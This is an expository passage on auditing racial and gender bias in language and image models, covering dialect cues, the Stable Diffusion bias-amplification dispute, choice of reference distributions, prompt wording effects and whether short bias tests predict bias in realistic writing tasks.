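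Vagrant Gautam, Arjun Subramonian, Anne Lauscher and Os Keyes describe the general problems with name-based methods in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024). Naming customs differ between places and change over time, people change their names, and the methods' errors affect some groups more than others. They advise researchers to decide first what they want to know about people, then ask whether names can provide it. Like a generated face, a name is a better guide to how readers will perceive a character than to any real person's identity. Researchers should therefore ask readers to find out how likely a name is to suggest a given ethnicity, and voter records are only a substitute.

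Names also carry information about class. The sociologist S. Michael Gaddis found in 2017 that Americans recognized a typically Black first name as Black less often when highly educated mothers tended to choose it. A test that uses only the most recognizable names may therefore measure reactions to poverty as well as race.

### Dialect as a cue

Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and Sharese King used dialect instead of names as the cue in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They adapted an experiment from linguistics in which listeners hear one speaker use two dialects and judge the voices as if they belonged to two people. They gave language models pairs of short texts, one in African American English and one in standard American English. In one set, the two texts in each pair had the same meaning. Without mentioning race,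 they prompted the models to predict what sort of person would say each text, or what job that person had.

The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor or psychologist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7 percent of the speakers of African American English and 62.1 percent of the speakers of standard English.

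When Hofmann and colleagues asked about Black people explicitly, the newer models gave mostly positive descriptions. Developers had trained those models on human ratings of their answers. This training seems to have made the models avoid insulting a named group without changing how they responded to its dialect. An audit that used only explicit labels would have missed most of the bias against the dialect.

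The models in that study included GPT-4 and several older ones, so the results are limited evidence about current systems. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, a 2025 study by Minh Duc Bui and colleagues including Hofmann, found similar prejudice in newer models, which associated dialect speakers with negative traits. Unlike in the earlier study, describing someone as a dialect speaker had a larger effect than showing text in the dialect. Developers may have trained models to be careful about Black people but not about speakers of German dialects such as Bavarian. Whatever the reason, auditors cannot assume that the indirect cue always reveals more bias than the label.

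Dialect, like names, is not a pure measure of race. Many Black Americans do not use African American English, some other Americans do, and informal writing can suggest youth or a lack of schooling to readers unfamiliar with dialects. Hofmann and colleagues also tested other varieties, such as Appalachian English, and found stronger negative associations for African American English, so a general bias against nonstandard English is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The comparison does not show how much of the remainder is about race and how much is about class, and some theorists doubt that the two can be separated.

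### Can a test change only race?

Many tests of bias change one word in a prompt and keep the rest the same. If a model generates different offices for "a Black lawyer" and "a white lawyer", or gives different advice to "Emily" and "Lakisha", the researcher attributes the difference to race. The design comes from studies of employers. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that invented applicants with typically white names got about 50 percent more callbacks than those with typically Black names, though their résumés were equivalent.

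Hanna and colleagues object to treating race as a personal attribute like height, because race consists of relations between groups and the institutions that maintain them. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann make a related argument that some supposed effects of sex are part of what makes it the social category it is. A society in which nobody associated women with caring for children, for example, would have a different category of "woman". Researchers often draw sex as one point in a diagram, with arrows to its effects, such as a person's occupation or choice of university department, and ask what would happen if sex changed and everything else stayed the same. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, there may be no way to change a person's sex, as a social category, while keeping all those other facts fixed.

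In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), Maya Sen and Omar Wasow treat race as a bundle of elements that includes skin color, names, dialect, neighborhood, religion and class. Researchers cannot assign a person a different race in an experiment, but they can vary some of these elements as cues and study how others react, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did. They can also compare people within one group who differ in a single element, such as Black defendants with lighter and darker skin.

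Suppose a language model reads 100 job applications of each of four kinds and recommends an interview this many times. The numbers are invented.

| Name | Standard American English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Emily | 60 | 41 |
| Lakisha | 58 | 35 |

A test that changed only the name, in standard English, would find a difference of two interviews, which might suggest that the model is nearly fair. Changing only the dialect reduces Emily's interviews by 19 and Lakisha's by 23. Changing both name and dialect lowers the number by 25. None of these differences is the effect of race, since each measures the model's response to particular elements of the bundle in a particular setting. The first row may not even keep race the same, because the model, like an employer, may take an Emily who writes in African American English for a Black woman.

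People sometimes take Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument too far. The 25 lost interviews in this example are real, and an applicant has good reason to object to them whether or not philosophers can isolate race as a cause. But under this argument, a researcher can't conclude from one small difference that there is no racial bias in general, and must also explain why a difference is wrong. If "a Muslim engineer" produces a woman in a headscarf and "an engineer" does not, the change might be a stereotype or a fair response to the request, and a researcher can't tell which from the size of the difference.

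Adding a racial label to an image prompt can also change the context it suggests. People rarely write "white engineer", so the phrase may suggest a context in which race is the subject, such as a news story about discrimination, whereas "engineer" alone already tends to produce white men. The prompts "a Black engineer" and "a white engineer" therefore differ from each other in which race they name, and from the neutral prompt in mentioning race at all. An auditor who wants to know what Black users see when they ask for an engineer needs the neutral prompt, and one who wants to know how the model portrays Black engineers needs the explicit one. To study that portrayal, Sen and Wasow's comparison within a group may be more useful than a comparison with white engineers. The auditor could ask for Black engineers with different names, ages, complexions and clothes, and check whether the model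 shows the same kind of person in the senior job every time.

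## The bias amplification dispute: what should a model's output be compared with?

Auditors who agree on categories and labels must still choose what to compare the resulting shares with. This choice led to a dispute over early versions of Stable Diffusion. One team compared the model's images with the American workforce and concluded that the model exaggerated real imbalances. Another compared them with its training images and traced most of the apparent exaggeration to a mismatch between the training captions and the test prompts.

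### Stable Diffusion and the American workforce

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten occupations. They generated 100 pictures for each occupation with the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by its name, and compared the results with US labor statistics for 2021. To label the pictures, they took portraits of people who had stated their own gender and race, and averaged the portraits' CLIP embeddings for each group. They gave each generated face the label of the group whose average its embedding most resembled.

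By this method, 99 percent of the generated software developers were white, while 56 percent of American software developers identified as white. Every generated housekeeper, nurse and flight attendant was female, though men also work in each of these jobs.

In the labor statistics, a larger share of cooks than of chefs were white, but the model's pictures showed mostly white chefs and mostly non-white cooks. Chefs earn nearly twice as much, so Bianchi and colleagues argued that the pictures reflected ideas about prestige. This seems right, because a model that only exaggerated the workforce's imbalances would not have reversed which job had the larger white share.

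The labels behind the 99 and 56 percent figures are less reliable than they might appear. CLIP had to label every face as white, Black or Asian, so no label suited a developer of Mexican descent. Stable Diffusion also uses part of CLIP to process prompts, so the labeller and the model may share some mistakes. Still, the 43-point gap is probably too large for these problems to explain.

Bianchi and colleagues used "stereotype amplification" to mean exaggerating real-world imbalances. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) object in *How I Met Your Bias* that bias amplification is usually measured against the training data, so the study's comparison with the workforce can't show it. If 99 percent of the developers in the training pictures were white, a model that copied its data perfectly would have produced the same result.

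### Engineers in the training data

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, could examine Stable Diffusion's training data because it came from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" and "A photo of an engineer at work". They then searched the captions for the occupation's name and randomly sampled 500 matching pictures. They used CLIP to label both sets by gender.

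They measured amplification with a formula from earlier work. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, then

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

A positive result means that the output is further from an even split than the training data. Women made up 10 percent of the generated engineers and 25 percent of the engineers in the training pictures, which gives

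|10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 points

Across all the occupations and prompts, the average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points.

The formula ignores direction, so an occupation that went from 70 percent women in training to 30 percent in the output would score zero. Seshadri and colleagues therefore excluded occupations whose majority switched, which avoids false zeros but leaves some potentially large changes out of the average. Another weakness is their filter for unclear pictures, which Lyu and colleagues later found to distort bias scores. Because Seshadri and colleagues filtered both the training and the generated pictures, some of the distortion may cancel out.

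### Why the captions mattered

The prompts never mentioned gender, but on average 59.5 percent of the training captions did. People seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Among training pictures of mechanics, 68 percent of those showing women had a gendered word in the caption, compared with 30 percent of those showing men.

This changes which pictures should be compared with the output for a prompt like "a mechanic". Suppose the training data contains 1,000 pictures of mechanics, 200 of them women. Removing the pictures with gendered captions leaves 64 women and 560 men, so the share of women falls from 20 percent to about 10. A model that learned perfectly from the remaining pictures would draw women about 10 percent of the time when the prompt had no gendered word, but an auditor who compared its output with all 1,000 pictures would report amplification.

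The same thing happened with engineers, where women made up 40 percent of those in pictures whose captions mentioned gender and 10 percent of those in pictures whose captions did not. Women also made up 10 percent of the generated engineers, so there is no amplification when the output is compared with the pictures whose captions did not mention gender. Seshadri and colleagues liken this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears when researchers look at each subgroup separately.

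The captions differed from the prompts in more than their use of gendered words. Captions containing "president" often referred to the head of a company or a sports association, whereas the model usually drew a national leader. Captions containing "teacher" included a percussion teacher and a yoga teacher, but the prompt produced people in classrooms. The researchers therefore used a language model to find the 500 captions for each occupation that most resembled the prompt. The table below shows how the average amplification, in percentage points, fell as the captions became more like the prompts.

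| Training captions in the comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions naming the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Only those without gendered words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Most similar, without gendered words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

The remaining amplification depended on the prompt. With the closest match, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", too small to distinguish from zero, but 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". Something other than the captions' wording may contribute, or the matching may still have been poor for that prompt.

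Finally, Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts, generating ten pictures from each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points. Part of this result is almost automatic, because a model given the caption "female mechanic" will nearly always draw a woman. For captions without gendered words, amplification was 2.05 points, which is small but statistically distinguishable from zero. This figure is a better estimate of how far the model departs from its training data when the caption doesn't specify gender.

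### What the correction changes

On these results, Stable Diffusion learned what people usually mean when they write "engineer" without a gender, and repeated that when the prompt didn't mention gender either. The claim that it took a moderate imbalance and made it more extreme is, for the most part, wrong. Hugging Face suggested a similar explanation for its "person" pictures, which is that people tend to specify what is unexpected.

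Whichever comparison is used, someone who asks for an engineer gets nine men for every woman, while the training pictures as a whole contained three men for every woman. The 15-point figure accurately describes that difference. The figure of zero is also accurate, but it comes from comparing the output with a subset of the data that is already 90 percent male.

The distinction matters most to developers, who would need to change how the model learns if training itself exaggerated the imbalance. If the captions caused it, adding more pictures of women engineers may do little as long as their captions all say "female engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people use.

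Later work has also found that the data explains much of the skew. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* compared the share of women in pictures captioned with a given word, such as "sailor" or "client", with the share in images that two early versions of Stable Diffusion generated for that word. A straight line relating the two shares accounted for about 64 percent of the variation between words. This figure does not measure amplification, because a straight line would still fit perfectly if a model doubled every word's distance from 50 percent.

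Some of the skew also arises after training. Most image models have a guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt shapes the picture. In Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, the gap between a group's share of the output and its target share has two parts:

total bias = (share at the chosen scale − share at a reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target share)

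Suppose the target is 25 percent women, and a model draws 22 percent at the reference guidance scale and 10 percent at the scale a user prefers. The total bias is −15 points, with −12 from the guidance setting and −3 from the model. Kim and colleagues found that higher scales push the output towards the majority group, including in FLUX.2, a recent model. Roos and colleagues found that sampling settings could reduce bias as well as increase it, without changing the trained model. An amplification score therefore applies to a model only at the settings used to measure it.

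### Four possible standards

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* treats equal shares and real-world shares as different normative targets, each based on a view of what the pictures ought to show. It also criticizes most studies for treating any gap as unfair, without allowing for statistical noise. Auditors compare a model's output with equal shares, a national workforce, the world workforce or the training data.

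The argument for equal shares is that a generated picture of an engineer doesn't depict a real person, so it doesn't need to match a workforce shaped partly by past exclusion. With two genders, the target is 50 percent each, though this leaves out people who are neither men nor women. For ethnicity, the target depends on the list of groups. With four groups, one of them Asian, the target for Asian people is 25 percent. If an auditor splits "Asian" into three categories, there are six groups, and the combined target for Asian people rises to 50 percent.

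Anyone who thinks pictures should not mislead people about who does a job will naturally compare a model's output with the national workforce. That comparison makes the present workforce the target even where discrimination helped to produce it. An auditor using this standard in 1960 would have approved of a model that drew almost no women lawyers.

The result also depends on which official category an auditor matches to the prompt, as with the cleaners and maids in the Stable Bias audit. *Newer Is Not Fairer* found that women made up 8 to 20 percent of the cleaners drawn by four versions of Stable Diffusion. In the United States, women hold about 29 percent of janitor and building cleaner jobs and about 89 percent of maid and housekeeping cleaner jobs. The shortfall is 9 to 21 points against the first category and 69 to 81 points against the second. The study used a weighted average of 46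 percent, which matches neither occupation. Similarly, its figure of 48 percent women for "scientist" combines physicists, about 20 percent of whom are women, with psychologists, about 75 percent of whom are.

The largest countries dominate world workforce figures because every worker counts equally, so the figures may not resemble the workforce of any country the user knows. They are also harder to find than American figures, though they may seem a fairer comparison for a product that people use everywhere.

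Comparing a model's output with its training data helps show where a skew comes from, but it is a poor way to judge whether the skew is acceptable. If the training pictures included no women engineers and the model drew none, its amplification score would be zero.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) proposes letting users choose the target. Its system lets them ask for equal shares, the shares found in a country or the world, or shares they set themselves. A language model then rewrites a prompt such as "a doctor" into versions that specify different skin tones, and the image model draws each version in the chosen proportion. This makes the choice visible, but most people will probably keep the default. A user who asks for "demographically neutral" pictures gets equal shares unless they choose otherwise, so the system's designers still had to decide what neutral means. A single picture can't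 match any distribution, and some people may prefer accurate portrayals while others prefer equal ones.

### Passing one test and failing another

Juan Manuel Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, compared the output of commercial image models with three of these standards. Contreras works for Aymara, a company that sells AI evaluations. Each model received 75 prompts, 25 each for jobs stereotyped as male, jobs stereotyped as female, and other jobs. The workforce figures are less reliable than official tables because Contreras took the median of figures that four language models were asked to look up.

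The amplification score in this study differs from the one Seshadri and colleagues used. It measures how much further the percentage of men is from 50 in the pictures than in the workforce, expressed as a percentage of the workforce's distance from 50. The results for male and female jobs are then averaged. The table shows the percentage of men for four of the models and for the workforce.

| | Male-stereotyped jobs | Female-stereotyped jobs | Other jobs | Score against US workforce | Score against world workforce |
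|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81 | 17 | 50 | | |
| World workforce | 85 | 20 | 53 | | |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64 | 38 | 44 | −59 | −59 |
| Imagen 4 Fast (Google) | 88 | 24 | 60 | +1 | −2 |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 96 | 16 | 88 | +26 | +23 |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96 | 4 | 40 | +44 | +43 |

Nova Canvas came closest to equal shares but was furthest from the workforce. Imagen 4 Fast matched the workforce almost perfectly, slightly amplifying bias relative to the United States and slightly reducing it relative to the world. That difference means little, because one more man among its 25 pictures for male-stereotyped jobs would have raised the American score by more than six points.

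The near-perfect score is also misleading, because Imagen 4 Fast drew too many men in both male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped jobs. This exaggerated the imbalance in the first group by about 22 percent and reduced it in the second by about 21 percent, and the two cancelled out. Gen-4, by contrast, drew almost only men in male-stereotyped jobs and almost only women in female-stereotyped ones, even though its overall share of men, 47 percent, looks balanced.

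Across all 13 models, men made up 93 percent of the pictures for male-stereotyped jobs, 68 percent for the others and 22.5 percent for female-stereotyped jobs. Men hold only 17 percent of female-stereotyped jobs in the American workforce, so on average the models overrepresented men in those jobs, although Contreras writes that they underrepresented men. The models exaggerated men's majority in jobs where men already had one, but on average they did not exaggerate women's.

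*The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared pictures from Ideogram and DALL·E 3 with Finnish statistics. In occupations where women hold 40 to 60 percent of the jobs in Finland, women made up 48 percent of Ideogram's pictures and 3 percent of DALL·E 3's. Ideogram's share of women fell within the Finnish range in all five groups of occupations. The ranges were wide, so this test is more lenient than Naik's five-point tolerance. Some occupations would also belong to a different group in another country, so the same pictures could pass when compared with Finnish statistics and fail when compared with that country's.

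### The wording of the prompt

A model's output can change with the wording of the prompt even when the reference distribution stays the same. Seshadri and colleagues found that "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly images of men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly images of women. An auditor who used only one of these prompts would have reached the wrong conclusion about how the model depicts attorneys in general.

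Describing a job instead of naming it can also change the result. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) tested Midjourney on 67 occupations both ways, with one picture per prompt. Men appeared in 82.1 percent of the pictures when the prompt named the occupation and in 65.7 percent when it described the role. The difference is 11 pictures, so its size is uncertain.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that sensitivity to wording increased in later versions of Stable Diffusion. Across five wordings, the standard deviation of the share of men rose from 9.6 points in version 1.5 to 13.3 in version 3 Medium. But each wording had only 20 pictures per occupation. Even if a model drew 77 percent men whatever the wording, the share in samples of 20 would have a standard deviation of about 9 points. Much of the measured sensitivity may therefore be due to chance, and the increase is weak evidence that newer models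 depend more on wording.

### English and German

*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, June 2026) reports a larger test of wording and language. The test used 151 occupations and five models: DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6.1, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and Playground v2.5. Some prompts named the occupation, some described it, as in "a person who manages finances for others as a profession", and some asked for a group. The dataset has 21,140 pictures, four per prompt.

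German makes it harder to write a neutral prompt. "Buchhalter" is grammatically masculine, but German speakers have traditionally used it for accountants of any gender, while "Buchhalterin" means a woman. Klassert and colleagues included both forms and a newer spelling with an asterisk, meant to cover everyone. The percentages of women, averaged over the five models, were as follows.

| Type of occupation | English prompts | German prompts |
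|---|---|---|
| Administrative and office | 56 | 47 |
| Business and management | 37 | 40 |
| Construction and maintenance | 14 | 30 |
| Healthcare and social services | 72 | 59 |
| Service and hospitality | 49 | 45 |
| Technical and engineering | 26 | 34 |

The German figures are closer to 50 percent in every row except service and hospitality, and Klassert and colleagues conclude that German prompts reduced the bias. That conclusion is doubtful. If the averages include the explicitly feminine prompts, these would raise the share of women in construction without showing anything about the models' defaults. The masculine German job titles raised the share of male faces to more than 80 percent for Playground and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. With the English titles, Playground had the highest male share of the five models, at about 70 percent.

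Describing the job or asking for a group reduced the gender imbalance in every model and both languages. A description may help partly because it avoids a word that the model associates with men. A description may also make the job less recognizable. Pictures matched their prompts better, as measured by CLIP, when the prompt named the occupation than when it described it.

DALL-E 3 was the most balanced. Its average distance from an even gender split was 0.195, compared with 0.381 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, on a scale where 0.5 would mean that every set showed only one gender. Sets of four fair coin tosses would average about 0.19, because they often split three to one. If the researchers scored each set of four portraits separately, DALL-E 3's result is close to what a perfectly balanced model would get.

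This is hard to reconcile with the Finnish study, in which DALL-E 3 drew almost no women in balanced occupations. The studies used different prompts, and DALL-E 3 automatically rewrites prompts before drawing, so small differences in wording could have large effects. OpenAI may also have changed the rewriting between the two tests. Either way, it would be a mistake to call DALL-E 3 "fair" or "biased" without giving the prompt.

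Klassert and colleagues also compared the pictures with German employment figures for 2024. They found no general increase in gender bias relative to the workforce, and in technical jobs every model except Playground drew a larger share of women than in the employment figures. This seems to contradict Bianchi and colleagues, but the comparison used broad sectors instead of single occupations. Suppose a sector has two jobs of equal size, one with 70 percent women and the other with 30 percent. A model that drew only women in the first and only men in the second would exaggerate the imbalance in both jobs but still match the sector's average of 50 percent.

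Language had a larger effect on perceived ethnicity. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the share of faces that software labelled White rose from 68 percent with English prompts to 97 percent with German ones. For DALL-E 3 it rose only from 43 to 46 percent, and for Playground it fell from 91 to 88. A German prompt may reasonably suggest a German setting, so some increase could be appropriate. But Germany, like France, publishes no official racial breakdown of its workforce for comparison. The labelling software also had only four groups, White, Black, Asian and Indian, and probably counted many Germans of Turkish descent as White.

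### The newest models

All five models in BAFIS date from 2024 or earlier. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested the attractiveness of faces from 27 image generators, including several successors to those models, such as GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2, Midjourney v8 and FLUX.2. There is less evidence about gender and occupation in models this recent. The Midjourney pictures in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, published in October 2026, showed men 73.9 percent of the time overall. Prompts naming an occupation produced women for 11 of the 67 occupations. Women held most of the jobs in seven of the eight for which the researchers had workforce figures.

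## Do short occupation tests predict bias in ordinary writing tasks?

When people ask a model to write about an engineer, they usually want a leaflet, a lesson or a story in which one appears. Auditors prefer short prompts, such as a request for an engineer alone, because they cost little to run and are easy to repeat. Developers have also cited short tests as evidence of progress. Anthropic and Google, for instance, both ran a question-answering test of bias on early language models and presented lower scores as improvements. Users benefit from better scores only if the models that achieve them also write less biased text in ordinary use.

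In *Bias in Language Models* (2025), Lum, Anthis and colleagues investigated whether short occupation tests predict bias in ordinary writing tasks. They call the short tests "trick tests" and want evaluators to move towards "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects" (RUTEd, pronounced "rooted"). They presented the final version at the July 2025 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

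### A fragment and three writing tasks

The short test comes from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. The researchers gave each model a fragment such as "accountant is" and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible next word. They added up the probabilities of eleven male words, such as "he", "his" and "boy", did the same for eleven female words, and rescaled the two totals to add up to 1. They repeated this for 40 occupations, half of them held mostly by men in the United States and half mostly by women.

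The test is odd because English sentences rarely continue "accountant is" with "his" or "boy", and rescaling the probabilities hides this. If the male words had a combined probability of 0.3 percent and the female words 0.1 percent, the test would record accountants as 75 percent male, even though the model would write something else 99.6 percent of the time.

The writing tasks used the same 40 occupations. The first asked for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be, for example, an accountant. The second asked for a short persona, a character sketch like those designers use to imagine their customers, with the accountant's name, age, gender and hobbies. The third asked for a very short paragraph about an accountant for someone learning English, with many third-person pronouns. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per occupation and task, for a total of nearly 49,000 across all models.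 The researchers dropped texts with no gendered pronouns. They counted each remaining text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and otherwise as female.

An earlier version of *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) covered seven models and included an additional short test, which asked who "he" was in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The final version dropped that test and added two models, GPT-4 and Mixtral. The remaining short test requires next-word probabilities, which the providers of those two models did not make available. The comparison between the short test and the writing tasks therefore still rests on seven models, three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM.

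### Three ways to score a model

Lum and colleagues calculated three scores. If mₒ and fₒ are the male and female shares for occupation o, and there are O occupations, then

neutrality = (1/O) Σ |mₒ − fₒ|

skew = (1/O) Σ (mₒ − fₒ)

stereotype = (1/O) Σ (sₒ − aₒ)

where sₒ is the share of the gender that holds most of the jobs in that occupation, and aₒ is the share of the other. Neutrality measures the distance from an even split, skew measures a general lean towards men, and the third score measures how closely the texts follow the stereotype.

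The scores can rank the same models differently, as in this invented example with two occupations.

| | Male carpenters (%) | Male nurses (%) | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Model A writes about male carpenters and female nurses, and its overall gender skew is zero because the two imbalances cancel out. Model B makes most characters male whatever their job, so its stereotype score is zero. A developer could accurately report a zero score for either model and advertise it as unbiased.

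### Little agreement

For each score, the researchers ranked the seven models by the short test and by each writing task, then calculated the rank correlation between the two orders.

| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average of the nine is 0.12. On the short test, the 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased of the three Llama 2 models. It was also the least biased in three of the nine comparisons with writing tasks, which is the number expected from random picks. Using the short test to pick the least biased of all seven models would have been wrong all nine times, but random picks would have had about a one in four chance of doing equally badly if the nine comparisons were independent.

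Results from the writing tasks also correlated weakly with one another. Across all nine models, and averaged over the three scores, the rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between personas and language exercises. Replacing the short test with a single realistic task would therefore not solve the problem. A parent generating stories might need a different model from a product designer generating personas.

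### How much seven models can show

With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The correlation of 0.57 for skew in bedtime stories falls short of that, but its rough 95 percent interval, from −0.3 to 0.9, is compatible with a strong relationship. The researchers would have needed nearly 30 models to have a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Their seven came from just two families, and models in the same family share much of their training. The results give no reason to trust the short test as a guide to writing tasks, but they can't establish that the two are unrelated.

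Some details of the scoring also add noise. Lum and colleagues treated the most negative skew as the least biased, so a model that made nearly every character female would have been rated less biased than a balanced one. The neutrality score can't reach zero in practice when it comes from a sample. A model that chose genders by coin toss would score about 0.14 with the 30 texts per occupation that the researchers used for Llama 2, and about 0.10 with the 64 they used for Flan-PaLM. The short test doesn't have this minimum because it uses the model's probabilities directly.

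The tasks are more realistic than "accountant is", but the researchers chose them from press coverage of how people use AI and wrote the prompts themselves. A real teacher would probably not ask for "many third person singular pronouns". The persona prompt asks for a gender, which could change the answer if developers have trained a model to be careful about gender. Lum and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the tasks, and advise a teacher who cares about the gender balance of exercises to test that exact use. They also recommend drawing prompts from collections of real conversations. They did not measure any effect on readers, so the study covers realistic use better than tangible effects.

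The pronoun rule sorts stories into only two genders. It excludes stories that call the child "they" throughout, so a model that wrote half its stories this way would get the same score as one that never did. The rule can also misclassify stories with several characters. If a girl learns carpentry from her grandfather and most of the pronouns refer to him, the story counts as male.

All nine models date from early 2024 or before, so none of the scores describes a current model.

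### One occupation at a time

The short test can also be checked within a single model, by asking whether the occupations that lean male in the test also lean male in the model's stories. Lum and colleagues did this for the three Llama 2 models and concluded that there was little correlation here too, but their own figures for skew suggest otherwise. Averaged over ten wordings of each prompt, the rank correlations across the 40 occupations ranged from 0.33 to 0.66 and were positive for every model and every task. With 40 occupations, chance would rarely produce even the lowest of these. Both kinds of test put carpenters and construction workers near the male end and housekeepers and receptionists near the female end. But relative to the other jobs, the short test made the most female-leaning ones look more female than the writing tasks did, and it made some jobs in between, such as lawyer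 and baker, look more male.

In the same analysis, when the researchers paired one wording of the short test with the average of ten wordings of a writing task, most of the correlations for skew fell to around zero or below. This is hard to interpret, because pairing single wordings of each had given mostly positive correlations, and averaging should make a measure steadier.

Across occupations, stereotype scores from the short test correlated strongly with those from personas (0.67 to 0.89) but negatively with those from bedtime stories (−0.65 to −0.20). Differences between tasks in the overall share of male characters could explain this. If a model makes most characters male in one task, its stereotype score will be high for carpenters and low for nurses. If it makes most characters female in another, the pattern reverses, even though carpenters are still more often male than nurses in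 both tasks.

The short test was also more sensitive to wording than the writing tasks were. Changing "accountant is" to "accountant is for" altered the results more than changing "child" to "young person" in the story prompt. An unstable measure can't correlate strongly with anything, so part of the disagreement may come from the poor quality of this short test, and a better one might agree somewhat more with the writing tasks.

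### The Word Embedding Association Test

An earlier version of this dispute concerned word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). The usual citation is the 2017 article by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. WEAT adapts the Implicit Association Test, replacing response times with cosine similarity.

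WEAT compares two sets of target words, X and Y, with two sets of attribute words, A and B. For each target word w, it calculates

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

A positive value means that w lies closer to A. The effect size is then

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all target words)

*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) illustrates the test with the target words "programmer" and "engineer" against "nurse" and "teacher", and the attribute words "he" and "man" against "she" and "woman". The similarities in this table are invented.

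| Word | Average similarity to "he", "man" | Average similarity to "she", "woman" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| programmer | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| engineer | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| nurse | 0.31 | 0.49 | −0.18 |
| teacher | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.06 |

The average of s is 0.14 for the first pair of jobs and −0.12 for the second, a difference of 0.26. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of the four values, about 0.14, gives an effect size of 1.9, out of a maximum of 2.

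Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied WEAT to embeddings trained on web text. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words (effect size 1.50), and typically white names were closer than typically Black names (1.41). The same embeddings also contained accurate information, such as women's share of different occupations. The researchers wanted to show that ordinary text carries human associations, and did so convincingly. They cautioned that a single comparison, such as finding "programmer" closer to "man" than to "woman", was far from conclusive evidence of a stereotype.

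Other researchers then repurposed WEAT to measure how biased a system built on the embeddings would be, but the formula is poorly suited to that. If every value of s in the table were ten times smaller, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and the effect size would still be 1.9. WEAT therefore measures how cleanly two sets of words separate, but a system that uses the embeddings may be affected by how far apart they are.

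### From embeddings to applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether intrinsic metrics predict extrinsic ones. An intrinsic metric, such as WEAT, measures bias within the model itself, while an extrinsic one compares how well an application works for different groups. The researchers trained embeddings with two common methods, word2vec and fastText, and deliberately made them more or less biased. They either removed from the training text some of the sentences that fitted a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", or some that contradicted it, or they moved word pairs closer together or further apart after training.

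They used each set of embeddings in two applications. Coreference resolution works out whom a pronoun refers to, and a biased system makes more mistakes when "she" refers to a farmer. Hate speech detection can be biased by missing more of the abuse aimed at one group. Across hundreds of trained systems, WEAT had no consistent relationship with the applications' bias. The clearest relationship was a moderate positive correlation in coreference with word2vec, which disappeared with fastText. In English hate speech detection, one way of altering the embeddings gave a positive correlation for missed abuse and the other gave a negative one, so the combined data showed no correlation. For gender in Spanish, no condition gave a positive correlation.

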